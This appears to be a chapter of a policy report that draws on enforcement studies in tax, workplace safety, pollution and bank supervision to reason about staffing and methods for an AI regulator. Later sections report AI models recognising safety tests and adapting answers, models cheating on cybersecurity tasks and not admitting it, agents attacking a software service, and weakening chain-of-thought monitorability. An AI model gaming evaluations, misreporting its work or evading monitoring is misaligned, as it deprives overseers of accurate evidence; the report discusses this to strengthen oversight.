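*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The experiment doubled the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others.

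The extra inspections, which were assigned at random, found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose, so Duflo and colleagues suspect that these extra visits went to the wrong plants. To estimate how much this mattered, they used data from the experiment to fit a model of a regulator that has a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. In the fitted model, half the plants receive less than one inspection a year, while those that look dirtiest may receive ten. In simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

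A ratio like that would explain the weak result. Suppose an agency chooses 100 plants to inspect and each visit removes three tons of pollution. It then adds 100 random visits that remove one ton each. Inspections double, but the total reduction rises only from 300 tons to 400.

The threefold figure comes from a model, though, and poor targeting is only one possible explanation. Another is that the regulator seldom punished moderate violations, so finding more of them gave plants little reason to change.

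The regulator chose which plants to inspect better than a lottery would have, but Duflo and colleagues conclude that it had poor information about plants' pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. It also could not rely on the plants' private auditors, since a separate experiment in Gujarat found that they understated pollution.

### Better choices with the same inspectors

OSHA's lottery allowed Johnson and colleagues to estimate the effect of sending the same number of inspectors to different workplaces. If OSHA had used machine learning to predict from past data where inspections would prevent the most injuries, it could have prevented up to twice as many. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. Either method would have been worth up to $850 million to society over the decade they studied.

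The workplaces with the most predicted injuries may not be the ones where an inspection would prevent the most. A nursing home where staff hurt their backs lifting patients may have more injuries than a metal-parts plant, but an inspector can probably do more about an unguarded press at the plant. Predicting injuries is much easier than predicting the effect of a visit, and choosing sites that way is nearly as effective.

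If each inspection prevented 4.8 serious injuries instead of 2.4, the cost per avoided injury would fall from about $1,400 to $700. To prevent as many injuries by hiring, OSHA would need roughly twice as many inspectors. But doubling is the top of the range and comes from a simulation based on past inspections. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), by the same researchers, still urged OSHA to adopt the approach.

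Predictions also depend on the accuracy of the reports behind them. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many fully compliant firms and misses dangerous firms that report inaccurately or have so far been lucky. An employer can lower its chance of inspection by hiding injuries. A regulator that concentrated on whichever AI developer reported the most safety incidents would give developers the same incentive to underreport.

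There is a good case for keeping some inspections random, because a firm that knows it ranks near the bottom of the list has little reason to fear being inspected. Random inspections also reveal problems that the ranking misses.

An AI regulator's inspectors will mostly have to choose what to examine inside each firm, from thousands of test results, internal messages and training records. With only about ten frontier developers, there is little need to choose between firms. There is no archive of past inspections from which a computer could learn where violations tend to be, so for some years these choices will depend on the judgment of experienced staff. It is mildly encouraging that the officials in Gujarat did much better than a lottery despite having poor data.

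### What random tax audits miss

Auditing the right taxpayer achieves little if the auditor looks in the wrong place. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) examined 105,167 random audits of US individual tax returns for 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people across most of the income distribution had failed to report about 4 to 5 percent of their true income, but they found only 0.6 percent unreported among the top 0.01 percent.

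Other IRS records suggest that the random audits found little unpaid tax among the very rich because they missed it, not because this group is unusually honest. Each year the IRS also audited about 17 percent of the group outside the random program, mostly people it had reason to suspect, and recommended $967 million a year in extra tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, that would be 1.2 percent of the tax the group owed, compared with less than 0.05 percent implied by the random audits.

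Part of the gap comes from foreign bank accounts. After the US government began cracking down on them in 2008, tens of thousands of people disclosed hidden accounts. In random audits before then, auditors had checked whether 98 of these people had declared their foreign accounts, and had flagged fewer than five. The sample is small, and it leaves out anyone an earlier audit had already forced to comply. But almost 7 percent of the top 0.01 percent later appeared on lists of likely offshore evaders, far more than the random audits had suggested.

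Private businesses account for another part. The highest earners received nearly half their reported income through partnerships and S corporations, businesses whose owners pay the tax on the profits. In random audits, the auditors examined the owner's return but rarely the business's books, and they found 4.6 percent of this income under-reported. When the IRS randomly audited 4,515 S corporations directly, for 2003 and 2004, it found that they had under-reported 19.5 percent of their income.

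The two figures cover different years, and only the first includes partnerships. Still, examiners from the same IRS division carried out both sets of audits under routine procedures, so greater expertise is unlikely to explain much of the difference. The examiners found more because they were looking at the business itself.

Expertise matters more when someone has deliberately hidden the evidence. In 78 percent of 178 prosecuted offshore cases, the owner held the money through at least one shell company, trust or similar structure. Guyton and colleagues argue that auditors would have needed more information, more resources or specialized training to detect this kind of evasion. They stress that the failure to detect it came from the procedures used at the time rather than an inherent flaw in random audits.

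They also offer a theory of why concealment is concentrated at the top. Hiding evasion well has a fixed cost, so it is worth paying only when a lot of money is at stake. Suppose a scheme costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of detection from 20 percent to 2 percent. For someone facing a $50,000 penalty, it lowers the expected penalty by only $9,000, so they won't buy it. For someone facing a $50 million penalty, it lowers the expected penalty by $9 million. If the authority doubles ordinary audits and the probabilities rise to 40 and 4 percent, the second person's saving rises to $18 million. As in the earlier model of firms that pay to hide violations, more audits of the same kind make concealment more attractive.

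A frontier developer facing a fine of up to $1.5 billion can afford to spend heavily on hiding violations. An inspector who reads only the developer's published safety report cannot check that report against the underlying records. Finding a hidden violation would require access to training records and raw test results, as well as engineers who could tell whether something was missing.

### Income that someone else reports

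Denmark's tax authority randomly chose half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers for thorough audits and did not audit the rest. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) found that evasion was close to zero on income that employers, banks and other third parties reported to the authority. It was around 40 percent on income that only the taxpayer reported. Total evasion was modest because third parties reported most income.

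The following year, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit. Like the earlier audits, the letters raised the income that people reported themselves. Neither kind of letter changed the income that third parties reported, which people had not been able to cheat on. The vaguer warnings to Norwegian importers had no such effect.

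US estimates follow the same pattern. According to IRS figures that Guyton and colleagues cite, people fail to report about 1 percent of income when a third party reports it and withholds tax. The unreported share is 7 percent with substantial third-party information, 19 percent with some, and 63 percent with little or none. Salaried and self-employed people also differ in other ways, so these figures alone don't prove that third-party reporting causes honesty. Together with the Danish audits, they are strong evidence that independent information produces much of the compliance people credit to audits.

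However, the third party has to be independent. An S corporation sends its owners an official statement of their income, but in 2017 two-thirds of S corporations had a single shareholder, who could control the statement's contents.

### Checking a developer's own results

Safety evaluations resemble self-reported income because the developer chooses the tests, runs them and reports the results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Future Society, two other organizations and several researchers wrote to EU leaders in November 2026. They pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and the use of computing power.

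A regulator could rerun a sample of the tests. Suppose a developer reports 50 results, five of them false, and inspectors choose ten at random to repeat. If repeating a test always exposes a false result, they have a 69 percent chance of finding at least one. If it does so only half the time, the chance falls to 42 percent. And if the developer has falsified only the one result that would have delayed a release, a perfect check of ten tests has a 20 percent chance of catching it. In the earlier example of a shortcut worth $417 million, even the maximum EU fine would deter the developer only if the chance of detection exceeded 28 percent. Inspectors therefore need to know which results matter most and check all of those.

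Information from outside the developer can help them decide where to look. The table compares the main sources.

| Source | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results from the developer | Measured dangers and how the developer tested for them | The developer chooses what to test and report |
| Compute records from a data center | When a large training run took place and how big it was | Little about the quality of safety tests |
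| Incident reports from victims and outside researchers | Harm or misbehavior that the developer missed or concealed | They arrive after the event |
| Whistleblowers | Skipped tests, altered results and ignored warnings | Someone has to know and be willing to take the risk |

Compute records show how much computing power a company used and when. They are the closest equivalent to an employer's wage report, because the data center already needs them to bill customers. They could expose a training run that a developer had failed to declare. But a developer that owns its data centers would be reporting on itself, like the sole owner of an S corporation. Some cloud companies are also large investors in the developers they serve, so they are less independent than an ordinary employer or bank.

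In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Winter describes how independent researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the software service RubyGems in May 2026. The researchers discovered this months after the attack. A regulator that relied on such outsiders would learn about some failures, but it could not know how many others had gone unnoticed.

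The European Commission has begun to collect its own information. According to Uuk, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Their answers are also self-reports, but the Commission can check them against accounts from the victims, who have no reason to understate an incident.

A test that never took place leaves no trace in any outside record, so whistleblowers are the source most likely to know about it. One reliable tip could direct inspectors to the right document among thousands, so a small unit that protects and interviews whistleblowers may find more than the same number of extra inspectors.

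### Tests on known dates

Even independent measurement can mislead if people know when it will happen. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied US air monitors that run only one day in six, on a schedule the government publishes in advance. Satellite data, which also cover the days when the monitors are off, showed that the air was about 1.6 percent cleaner on average when the monitors were running. The six-day cycle moves through every day of the week, so differences between weekdays and weekends cannot explain the gap.

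The difference was larger in periods of high pollution, when cities were at greater risk of breaching federal limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local officials helped coordinate the reductions and may have been gaming the monitors themselves.

A gap of 1.6 percent is small, but an AI developer could create a larger one, because it can change a model's settings in minutes, while a city cannot easily cut its pollution for a day. If inspectors announce a test date, the developer could give them a more cautious version than its customers use, or postpone a risky internal experiment until they leave.

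Inspectors can make this harder by testing the version that customers use, on dates they choose at random through the year. They also need technical records to confirm which version they tested. For models that a company uses only internally, inspectors would need access to the company's systems, because there is no public version to sample.

Surprise inspections may not be enough, because a model can sometimes recognize a test by its content. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers that evaluators expect and behave differently with real users. Unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal the test, so inspectors have to build convincing imitations of ordinary work, which takes more time and skill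 than running a standard set of questions.

Models also cheat on tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave five of them cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A score can therefore be wrong even when the developer reports it honestly. Inspectors have to read the record of how the model reached its answer, which makes each test slower to check.

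### Models that are harder to monitor

These problems seem to be getting worse. The institute's *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how AI systems might become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. The institute then tracked the properties that make oversight possible in its own tests of frontier models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of those properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

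OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which developers monitor for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's researchers measured how well models can reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. Both are imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but together they led the researchers to expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way. OpenAI has relied on this kind of monitoring in its own safety arguments, so it has little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

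As monitorability declines, a regulator with the same staff will find less each year. The agency in the earlier example noticed 60 percent of violations and proved half of them. If better-hidden misbehavior reduces the share it notices to 40 percent, its detection probability falls from 30 to 20 percent. The developer in the example of the $417 million shortcut would comply at 30 percent but violate the rule at 20 percent, even though the number of inspectors and the maximum fine had not changed.

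More staff can make up for some of this loss, but not if the evidence doesn't exist. A tax auditor can recover a missing invoice from the customer who received it, but no one has a copy of reasoning that a model never wrote down. Winter argues that developers should not gain capabilities at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize their models. A legal duty to keep models monitorable would serve the same purpose as record-keeping rules for taxpayers. The Commission has at least raised the issue by also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

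Inspectors do not need to monitor a model to establish whether a company met some important duties, such as filing a report on time, running a required test or telling the regulator about an incident. This is another reason to begin with such cases.

### AI tools for inspectors

AI could also help inspectors, but the evidence for large gains is thin. The best evidence is still the estimate for OSHA's choice of inspections. That method was trained on thousands of randomly assigned inspections, so the result doesn't apply to a regulator with about ten firms and almost no past cases.

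Inspectors are more likely to use a language model to read material. It could search a developer's documents for contradictions, compare a safety report with the raw test results, or pick out the few conversations that an engineer should examine. Companies already use models in similar ways. According to Taylor and colleagues, it is now common for one model to review another's actions, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI uses AI agents to look for misbehavior in its models. This shows that developers find the tools useful, but it doesn't show how much more a government inspector would find with them.

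The gain also depends on how inspectors spend their time. Suppose reading takes 40 percent of the time spent on a case and a tool makes it four times as fast. The case then takes 70 percent as long, and each inspector can handle about 43 percent more cases. Even if reading took no time, output would rise by only 67 percent, because interviews, legal procedure and negotiation would take as long as before. Developers can also use similar tools to prepare their answers, which could leave inspectors with more to read.

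Checking for the tool's mistakes will use up some of the time it saves. A model that cheats on a cybersecurity task may also list documents as read when it skipped them, and a developer's lawyers would quickly exploit an invented finding. An inspector therefore has to confirm anything that goes into a case file and recheck a sample of the documents the tool has cleared. An agency could measure the net gain cheaply by planting known errors in a set of old files, giving the tool to a random half of its inspectors, and counting how many errors each group finds in a week.

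## What happens when a regulator gains or loses staff

When an agency loses most of its staff, every firm it oversees may change its behavior, including firms that were not due for an inspection. Studies of individual inspections and penalties cannot measure this overall effect, but researchers have measured it in banking and tax, where a few agencies gained or lost staff for reasons unrelated to firms' behavior.

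### The supervisors who would not move to Dallas

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised US savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took government-insured deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. The bank in Little Rock covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. Texas had wanted the office moved to Dallas since the 1950s. The national board approved the move in 1983, mainly because Dallas had better transport links.

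The bank moved that September, only a few months later, and offered its employees little help with relocating. Thirty-seven of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned, including the chief. Most of the eleven who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants. That left two field agents for almost 500 thrifts, and they split the district along the Red River. Later in the decade, regulators considered three thrifts per supervisor the normal maximum.

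Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment because nobody had decided that these thrifts needed less supervision and the rules did not change. Before the move, the bank's president had warned the national board that supervisors' skills were hard to find in any job market. Most of the details here come from an earlier version of the paper, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*.

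A separate group of federal examiners checked the thrifts' books. Few of them left at once, but the move disrupted their work, and examinations per thrift fell by 28 percent over the next year. That figure understates the loss because most of the remaining examinations took part of a day instead of several days.

Rebuilding the examiner staff was slow. At the end of 1983 the White House budget office ordered staff reductions, and the district needed an exemption to recruit more examiners. In fiscal year 1984, 43 percent of its examiners were trainees, compared with 22 percent nationwide, according to the 2017 draft by Kandrac and Schlusche.

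### Risky lending and the 1986 surge

Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had given thrifts more freedom to lend for commercial property, land and construction. Few thrift managers knew these markets, and the loans defaulted more often than home mortgages. Kandrac and Schlusche measured risk-taking as the share of a thrift's assets in such loans and in certain subsidiaries. They studied only federally chartered thrifts because those faced the same rules everywhere. About 170 of these thrifts were in the ninth district.

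Before the move, the share followed the same trend in the ninth district as elsewhere. Afterwards it rose by 5 percentage points more in the ninth district, or by about 3.5 points after adjusting for local economic conditions and differences between thrifts. These figures are averages for the period up to June 1985. By the end of that year the gap was more than 7 points.

Thrifts could absorb almost no losses because their average net worth, excluding intangible items such as goodwill, was below 1 percent of assets. If the average thrift put an extra 7 percent of its assets into risky loans and lost a seventh of that money, it would lose 1 percent of its assets and become insolvent.

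The ninth district's thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent faster than others. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly because regulators allowed thrifts to count certain accounting items as capital. Without those items, the ratio fell by about 1 percentage point relative to thrifts elsewhere.

At the beginning of 1986 the national board borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts and sent them to the ninth district for six weeks. Examinations rose to more than three times their 1985 level, and enforcement actions rose by 76 percent. Staff also referred more than 500 criminal cases to the Justice Department. The gap in risky lending stopped widening when the borrowed staff arrived.

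The surge was small compared with the loss of staff. It added about 29 person-years of work (250 people for six weeks), while losing 37 people for two years removed 74. A regulator may therefore be able to stop a deterioration by borrowing staff for a short time, although in this case the thrifts had already made the loans before the surge.

The evidence that the surge caused this halt is weaker than the evidence that the resignations caused the rise. Oil prices were falling in the mid-1980s, which could have reduced demand for building loans in Texas and Louisiana at about the same time.

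### Ruling out the Texas economy

Oil is also the obvious alternative explanation for the rise itself. Texas had an energy-driven property boom in the early 1980s, and its thrifts were notorious for risky lending. Kandrac and Schlusche tested this explanation by using different comparisons. The table gives the 2017 draft's results as ranges because each comparison used several sets of statistical adjustments.

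| Comparison | Extra rise in risky lending, in percentage points of assets |
|---|---|
| Ninth district and all other districts | 3.3 to 5.0 |
| Ninth district and the neighboring Atlanta district | 2.7 to 4.7 |
| Ninth district and similar thrifts elsewhere | 3.3 to 5.1 |
| Arkansas and Missouri | 4.7 to 9.1 |
| Ninth district and five other oil states | 2.9 to 4.1 |
| Texas and the rest of the ninth district | −1.8 to 1.1, not statistically significant |
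| Commercial banks in the ninth district and elsewhere | No statistically significant difference |

Arkansas and Missouri are neighbors, and neither produced much oil, but only Arkansas lost its supervisors. The most convincing result is that commercial banks' lending did not become noticeably riskier. These banks operated in the same local economy and could make the same kinds of loans, but they had a different regulator.

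Kandrac and Schlusche found no difference in extra risk-taking between thrifts with high and low net worth. This is evidence against the possibility that thrifts in the district were gambling to recover from a hidden loss, because the weakest thrifts should then have taken the most extra risk.

These checks cover the period up to June 1985, so they do not test whether the surge ended the rise. The evidence also comes from one event in one district, so there is some chance that thrifts there were responding to something the researchers did not measure.

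### What the failures cost

To estimate how many thrifts failed as a result, Kandrac and Schlusche measured how strongly risky loans and weak capital predicted failure in other districts, then applied those relationships to the extra risk in the ninth. This implied that the probability of failure rose by 5 percentage points, from a baseline of 26 percent. They attribute about 24 failures to the loss of supervision and estimate that these cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion, or more than $10 billion in 2018 dollars.

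The researchers call this calculation naive, and its result may be too high. Twenty-four failures is 5 percent of 480, so the figure seems to cover all the thrifts in the district, but the researchers measured risk-taking only in the 170 that were federally chartered. For those 170, the same method gives about 8.5 failures and $1.9 billion, which is still about $50 million for each person who resigned.

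Thrifts in the district also stayed open longer after getting into trouble. Among thrifts that eventually failed, those in the ninth district had about three times the odds of being below the minimum capital requirement a year before failing. Their failures cost the insurance fund about 30 percentage points more, as a share of the thrift's assets, than similar failures elsewhere. Commercial bank failures in the district did not show this extra cost.

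The supervisors who left had not been especially effective. Many considered their agency "the most ineffectual supervisor in the United States," according to a later version of the paper quoted in Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020). Kandrac and Schlusche infer that modern supervisors can be expected to restrain banks too. But insured deposits and thin capital gave thrifts an unusual incentive to gamble, because the insurance fund would bear most of the losses. An AI developer has more of its own money at stake, though it too may not bear all the losses from a disaster.

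How the agency lost its staff may matter as much for an AI regulator as the size of the effect. An administrative decision about office location drove out most of a specialized team within months, and the agency was still understaffed more than two years later. AI regulators also need people with rare skills, and developers can offer those people jobs.

### Closed field offices

Bank regulators sometimes close a local office and transfer supervision of its banks to a more distant one. Those banks may then take more risk if the new supervisors know less about them, or less risk if the old supervisors had become too friendly with local bankers.

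Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied field office closures by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises nationally chartered US banks. They used old internal telephone directories to locate its offices from 1984 to 2014. The agency tended to close a small office when a larger one nearby was losing business, so the closures did not depend on how the small office's own banks were doing.

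*Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?*, the researchers' summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that after a regulator's office closed, the affected banks' capital fell by 3.7 percent relative to other banks in the same metropolitan area. For a bank with capital equal to 8 percent of assets, that would be a drop to about 7.7 percent. The affected banks also raised their dividends by 10 percent more than unaffected banks, and more of them failed two to three years later. Slides by Gopalan and colleagues add that capital rose by a similar amount when an office opened nearby, and that closures had no effect on state-chartered banks in the same places.

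Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, found much the same for small local banks under three federal regulators between 2002 and 2013. After a regulator closed an office, affected banks increased their lending by 6 to 10 percent, mostly in riskier categories, and set aside less money for bad loans. They were also more likely to fail in the 2008–09 financial crisis. The effect was larger when the office that took over was farther away.

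These studies measure distance more than staffing. Gopalan and colleagues compared banks under the same office, so both groups had the same number of supervisors available. The results suggest that an agency can lose some influence without cutting any posts if its staff have less contact with the firms. Distance may matter less in AI oversight because much of the evidence about a developer is electronic, but an inspector in Brussels will still have few informal conversations with engineers in San Francisco.

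### More staff per taxpayer in Indonesia

*Tax Administration versus Tax Rates* (Basri, Felix and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on adding staff. In 2007 Indonesia's tax authority set up special offices in 13 regions and moved the largest firms there, about 330 per region, or 4 percent of corporate taxpayers. The special offices had one account representative and one auditor for every 17 to 26 firms. At ordinary offices, each representative or auditor handled 56 to 125 firms, as well as hundreds or thousands of individual taxpayers.

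The two kinds of office were otherwise similar. They had the same computer systems and structure, applied the same tax law, and had staff with about eight years' experience on average.

Over the next six years, the firms that moved paid 127 percent more tax than they otherwise would have. The additional administration cost about 1.5 percent of the additional revenue. The government would have had to raise the top rate for all firms from 30 to 38 percent to collect as much extra corporate income tax.

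Firms in the special offices reported higher revenues, higher costs and more employees, but unchanged profit margins. Basri and colleagues conclude that these firms began to declare parts of their business that they had been hiding. Ordinary offices had concentrated their limited attention on their largest firms, which gave smaller ones a reason not to grow. The special offices had enough staff to treat their firms more evenly.

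The effect after six years was 1.5 to 2.5 times as large as after two, even though staffing hardly changed. Officers may have come to know their firms better, or firms may have needed time to adjust. Either way, a legislature that judged a new AI regulator after two years might see less than half of the effect the same staff would eventually have.

Officials had chosen the firms by size rather than at random and had not kept the exact formula, so Basri and colleagues compared them with other firms in the same region that had reported similar revenue and paid similar tax. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change. The estimate reflects more than tougher enforcement, because officers also had more time to answer questions and firms in the special offices were somewhat more satisfied with the service.

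Returns this high are not typical. Basri and colleagues cite a Brazilian program that lent cities money to improve taxpayer registers and simplify audits, but raised only about as much as it cost. In Indonesia, the extra effort went to a few large firms that owed a lot of tax and had been hiding much of their business.

### Staying below the threshold in Spain

Firms try to avoid a well-staffed office, which is further evidence that it affects them. In Spain, a special unit monitors companies that report more than €6 million in revenue. It devotes more resources to verifying their transactions (Almunia and López-Rodríguez, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*). The published version of that paper, *Under the Radar* (2018), found that unusually many firms report revenue just below the threshold.

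Basri and colleagues also report, from the same research, that firms above the threshold declare a value-added tax base 20 percent higher than firms below it. This is weaker evidence about the unit's effect, because firms partly choose which side of the threshold to be on.

More firms stayed below the threshold in sectors where transactions leave a longer paper trail. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez infer that monitoring and records reinforce each other. Extra time is of little use to a tax inspector who has no invoices to check. Similarly, an AI regulator would gain more from additional engineers if developers had to keep detailed records of training and testing.

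The Spanish result also suggests a risk in laws that put the heaviest duties on AI companies above a certain size. A company close to the threshold might understate its size or divide its work between subsidiaries to avoid those duties, though the largest developers are too far above any likely threshold to escape it.

### Budget cuts at the IRS

*How do IRS Resources Affect the Corporate Audit Process?* (Nessa, Schwab and colleagues, 2020) found that when the IRS had more resources, its auditors proposed additional tax more often and in larger amounts, but the agency collected a smaller share of what they proposed. One possible reason is that auditors with more time also pursue weaker claims.

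That pattern implies diminishing returns, though not necessarily poor ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra auditors raise proposed tax from $100 million to $150 million while the share collected falls from 60 to 50 percent. Proposed tax grows by half, but collections grow by only a quarter, from $60 million to $75 million. The additional $15 million may still far exceed the auditors' salaries.

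CBS News' *IRS budgets cuts costing the feds billions of dollars* reports that the IRS lost $13.7 billion to budget cuts between 2002 and 2014, and that researchers estimate it could have collected over $34 billion more from large corporations if it had spent that money on enforcement. Erin Towery, one of the researchers, said the IRS missed this revenue mostly because it audited fewer returns. This estimate is less reliable because budget cuts, unlike the resignations in Little Rock, are related to politics and the economy.

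As the IRS's budget shrank, audit rates fell by 40 percent for returns filed between 2010 and 2014, but revenue per hour of auditing stayed about the same. In principle, an agency with less money should cut its least useful work first. The Tax Policy Center's *Effects of Recent Reductions in the Internal Revenue Service's Appropriations* explains that if the IRS always chose the most profitable audits, the average return on them would rise as its budget fell.

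IRS audits of large businesses may have become less productive. The share that ended with no change to the tax bill rose as enforcement funding declined, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Too Many IRS Audits of Big Businesses Result In No Change*. The IRS surveyed its staff about the reason and got many theories but no definite answer. Outside tax experts blamed the loss of money and staff. If they are right, cuts also reduce the quality of the remaining audits, so a regulator cannot assume it will lose only its least valuable work.

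### The staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have estimated yet how the recent staff cuts at the IRS, OSHA and the EPA have changed compliance, injuries or pollution. The harm could be smaller than the recent fall in OSHA inspections suggests if the agency dropped its least useful visits, or larger if the remaining visits became shorter, as they did in the ninth district.

The delay is normal. The IRS may audit a return several years after the tax year it covers, which is why the study by Nessa and colleagues stopped at 2014. Researchers could detect the thrifts' risky lending quickly only because thrifts filed financial reports every three or six months. Many of the resulting failures came years later.

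### How returns change as staff grow

Damage can be severe when staffing falls close to zero, and a few more officers can achieve a great deal when they focus on firms that had received little attention. There is much less evidence on how many staff are enough. The IRS results are mixed. The agency collects a smaller share of the tax it proposes as its resources grow, but its revenue per audit hour did not rise when audits were cut.

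AI regulators will also start with a different ratio of staff to firms. The Little Rock office had one employee for every ten thrifts before the move, counting clerical staff, and one field agent for every 250 afterwards. Indonesia's special offices had one auditor for about 20 firms. An AI regulator with 50 staff overseeing ten developers would have five people for each firm, although each firm would be far larger and harder to understand than a thrift. The largest banks are the closest comparison. Lim and colleagues cite research in which banks that were among the five largest in their Federal Reserve district, and so received more supervisory attention, took less risk than similar banks elsewhere.

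The shape of the curve matters when a government decides whether to expand a regulator. Suppose that 50 staff give an AI regulator a 30 percent chance of detecting and proving a violation. If returns are constant, 100 staff give it a 60 percent chance. If the second 50 instead catch 30 percent of the violations that the first 50 miss, the chance is 51 percent. In the earlier example, a developer whose revenue had doubled would give up the $417 million shortcut only if that chance exceeded 56 percent. Doubling the staff would deter the developer in the first case but not in the second. No existing study shows which case applies.

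## Permanent supervision of a few large firms

A regulator that oversees about ten firms can give each one its own team, as bank supervisors do for the largest banks. Each bank's team meets its managers often, reads its internal reports and compares its practices with those of other banks. When supervisors find a weakness, they usually send the bank a confidential demand with a timetable for fixing it, then track its progress. If the bank is too slow, they can lower its supervisory rating, issue a public order, restrict its growth or dividends, or fine it.

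Little supervisory work ends in a public penalty, so counting penalties misses most of it. Comparing closely supervised banks with others is also misleading, because supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble.

### Big banks in small districts

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got around this problem by using the boundaries of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, which date from a law of 1913. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own US banks, and each district has its own supervisors, who concentrate on the largest banks there. In 2014 the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion could therefore expect more attention in St. Louis than in New York, regardless of how risky it was.

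In an earlier version of the study, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) used supervisors' time records for 2006 to 2014 to show that the top banks in each district, roughly the five largest, received two to three times as many supervisory hours as similar banks elsewhere. They matched each top bank with two lower-ranked banks in other districts that had a similar size, structure, mix of business and share of local deposits, and compared the two groups from 1991 to 2014.

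| Outcome | Top banks compared with their matches |
|---|---|
| Share of loans in serious arrears | 25% lower |
| Volatility of that share | About 25% lower |
| Volatility of return on assets | 40% lower |
| Return on assets | No significant difference |
| Growth in assets and loans | No significant difference |

The difference in bad loans is only marginally significant, and weaker still in a comparison that controls for conditions in each district. The differences in volatility are more robust. Closer supervision seems to matter most when the whole industry is in difficulty, since the gap in bad loans was wider then.

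Hirtle and colleagues also estimate that 20 percent more supervisory hours reduce earnings volatility by 9 to 10 percent. That lowers default risk as much as extra capital worth 1.5 to 2 percent of assets would. If every further 20 percent had the same effect, doubling the hours would cut volatility by about a third, which is close to the 40 percent in the table.

How supervisors achieved this is unclear. Top banks did not receive significantly more formal demands than their matches and were no more likely to have a chief risk officer. They may have resolved supervisors' concerns faster, but that result is not statistically significant. Frequent questions from supervisors may strengthen the bank's own risk managers in arguments with colleagues who want to lend more.

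The findings call for caution because banks were not randomly assigned to districts, and being the leading local bank may itself make a bank steadier. The study also excludes the very largest banks because they have no equivalents elsewhere. All the matched top banks had less than $100 billion in assets, so the study provides no direct evidence about the banks that most resemble frontier developers.

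In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz studied a change in the strictness of supervision rather than the hours spent on it. In 2011 the US government abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency, and stricter federal agencies took over its banks. These banks then increased their lending to small businesses by about 10 percent. Granja and Leuz attribute this partly to the new supervisors, who made banks correct weaknesses in their management and lending. Like the Federal Reserve study, theirs suggests that strict supervision doesn't necessarily hold back a firm's business.

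### Companies that are certain of an audit

The evidence from corporate tax is less encouraging. In the 1960s the IRS set up a program to audit the largest and most complex US companies every year. Each company had a team of agents, industry specialists and experts in fields such as engineering at its main office for much of the year. *Tax Reporting Behavior Under Audit Certainty* (Ayers, Seidman and Towery, 2019) found that companies' tax payments did not change when they entered the program.

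*Taxpayer Behavior Under Audit Certainty*, an earlier summary of the research by Ayers, Towery and Seidman, compares 405 companies that joined the program between 2000 and 2011 with similar companies outside it and with others that had been in it for at least four years. The new entrants paid tax at about the same rate as both groups, but they set aside more money for tax they might have to pay later. Managers therefore seem to have changed their expectations without changing their tax returns.

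One explanation is that the audit team can miss things because it cannot check every transaction. Another is that a company that expects an audit whatever it does has no reason to limit its claims to avoid one. It may even claim more, as an opening bid in a negotiation. Ayers and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which Minnesota told some taxpayers that it would examine their returns closely. Those with high incomes then reported owing less tax.

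The two versions of the study differ on whether the program brought in more money in other ways. The summary reports larger settlements with companies in the program and concludes that the teams earned revenue by disallowing claims. The published article concludes that the program had no greater enforcement effect than the IRS's ordinary audits of large corporations. The article's conclusion is safer, but it is based on a comparison of two kinds of auditing and does not show that auditing large companies is useless.

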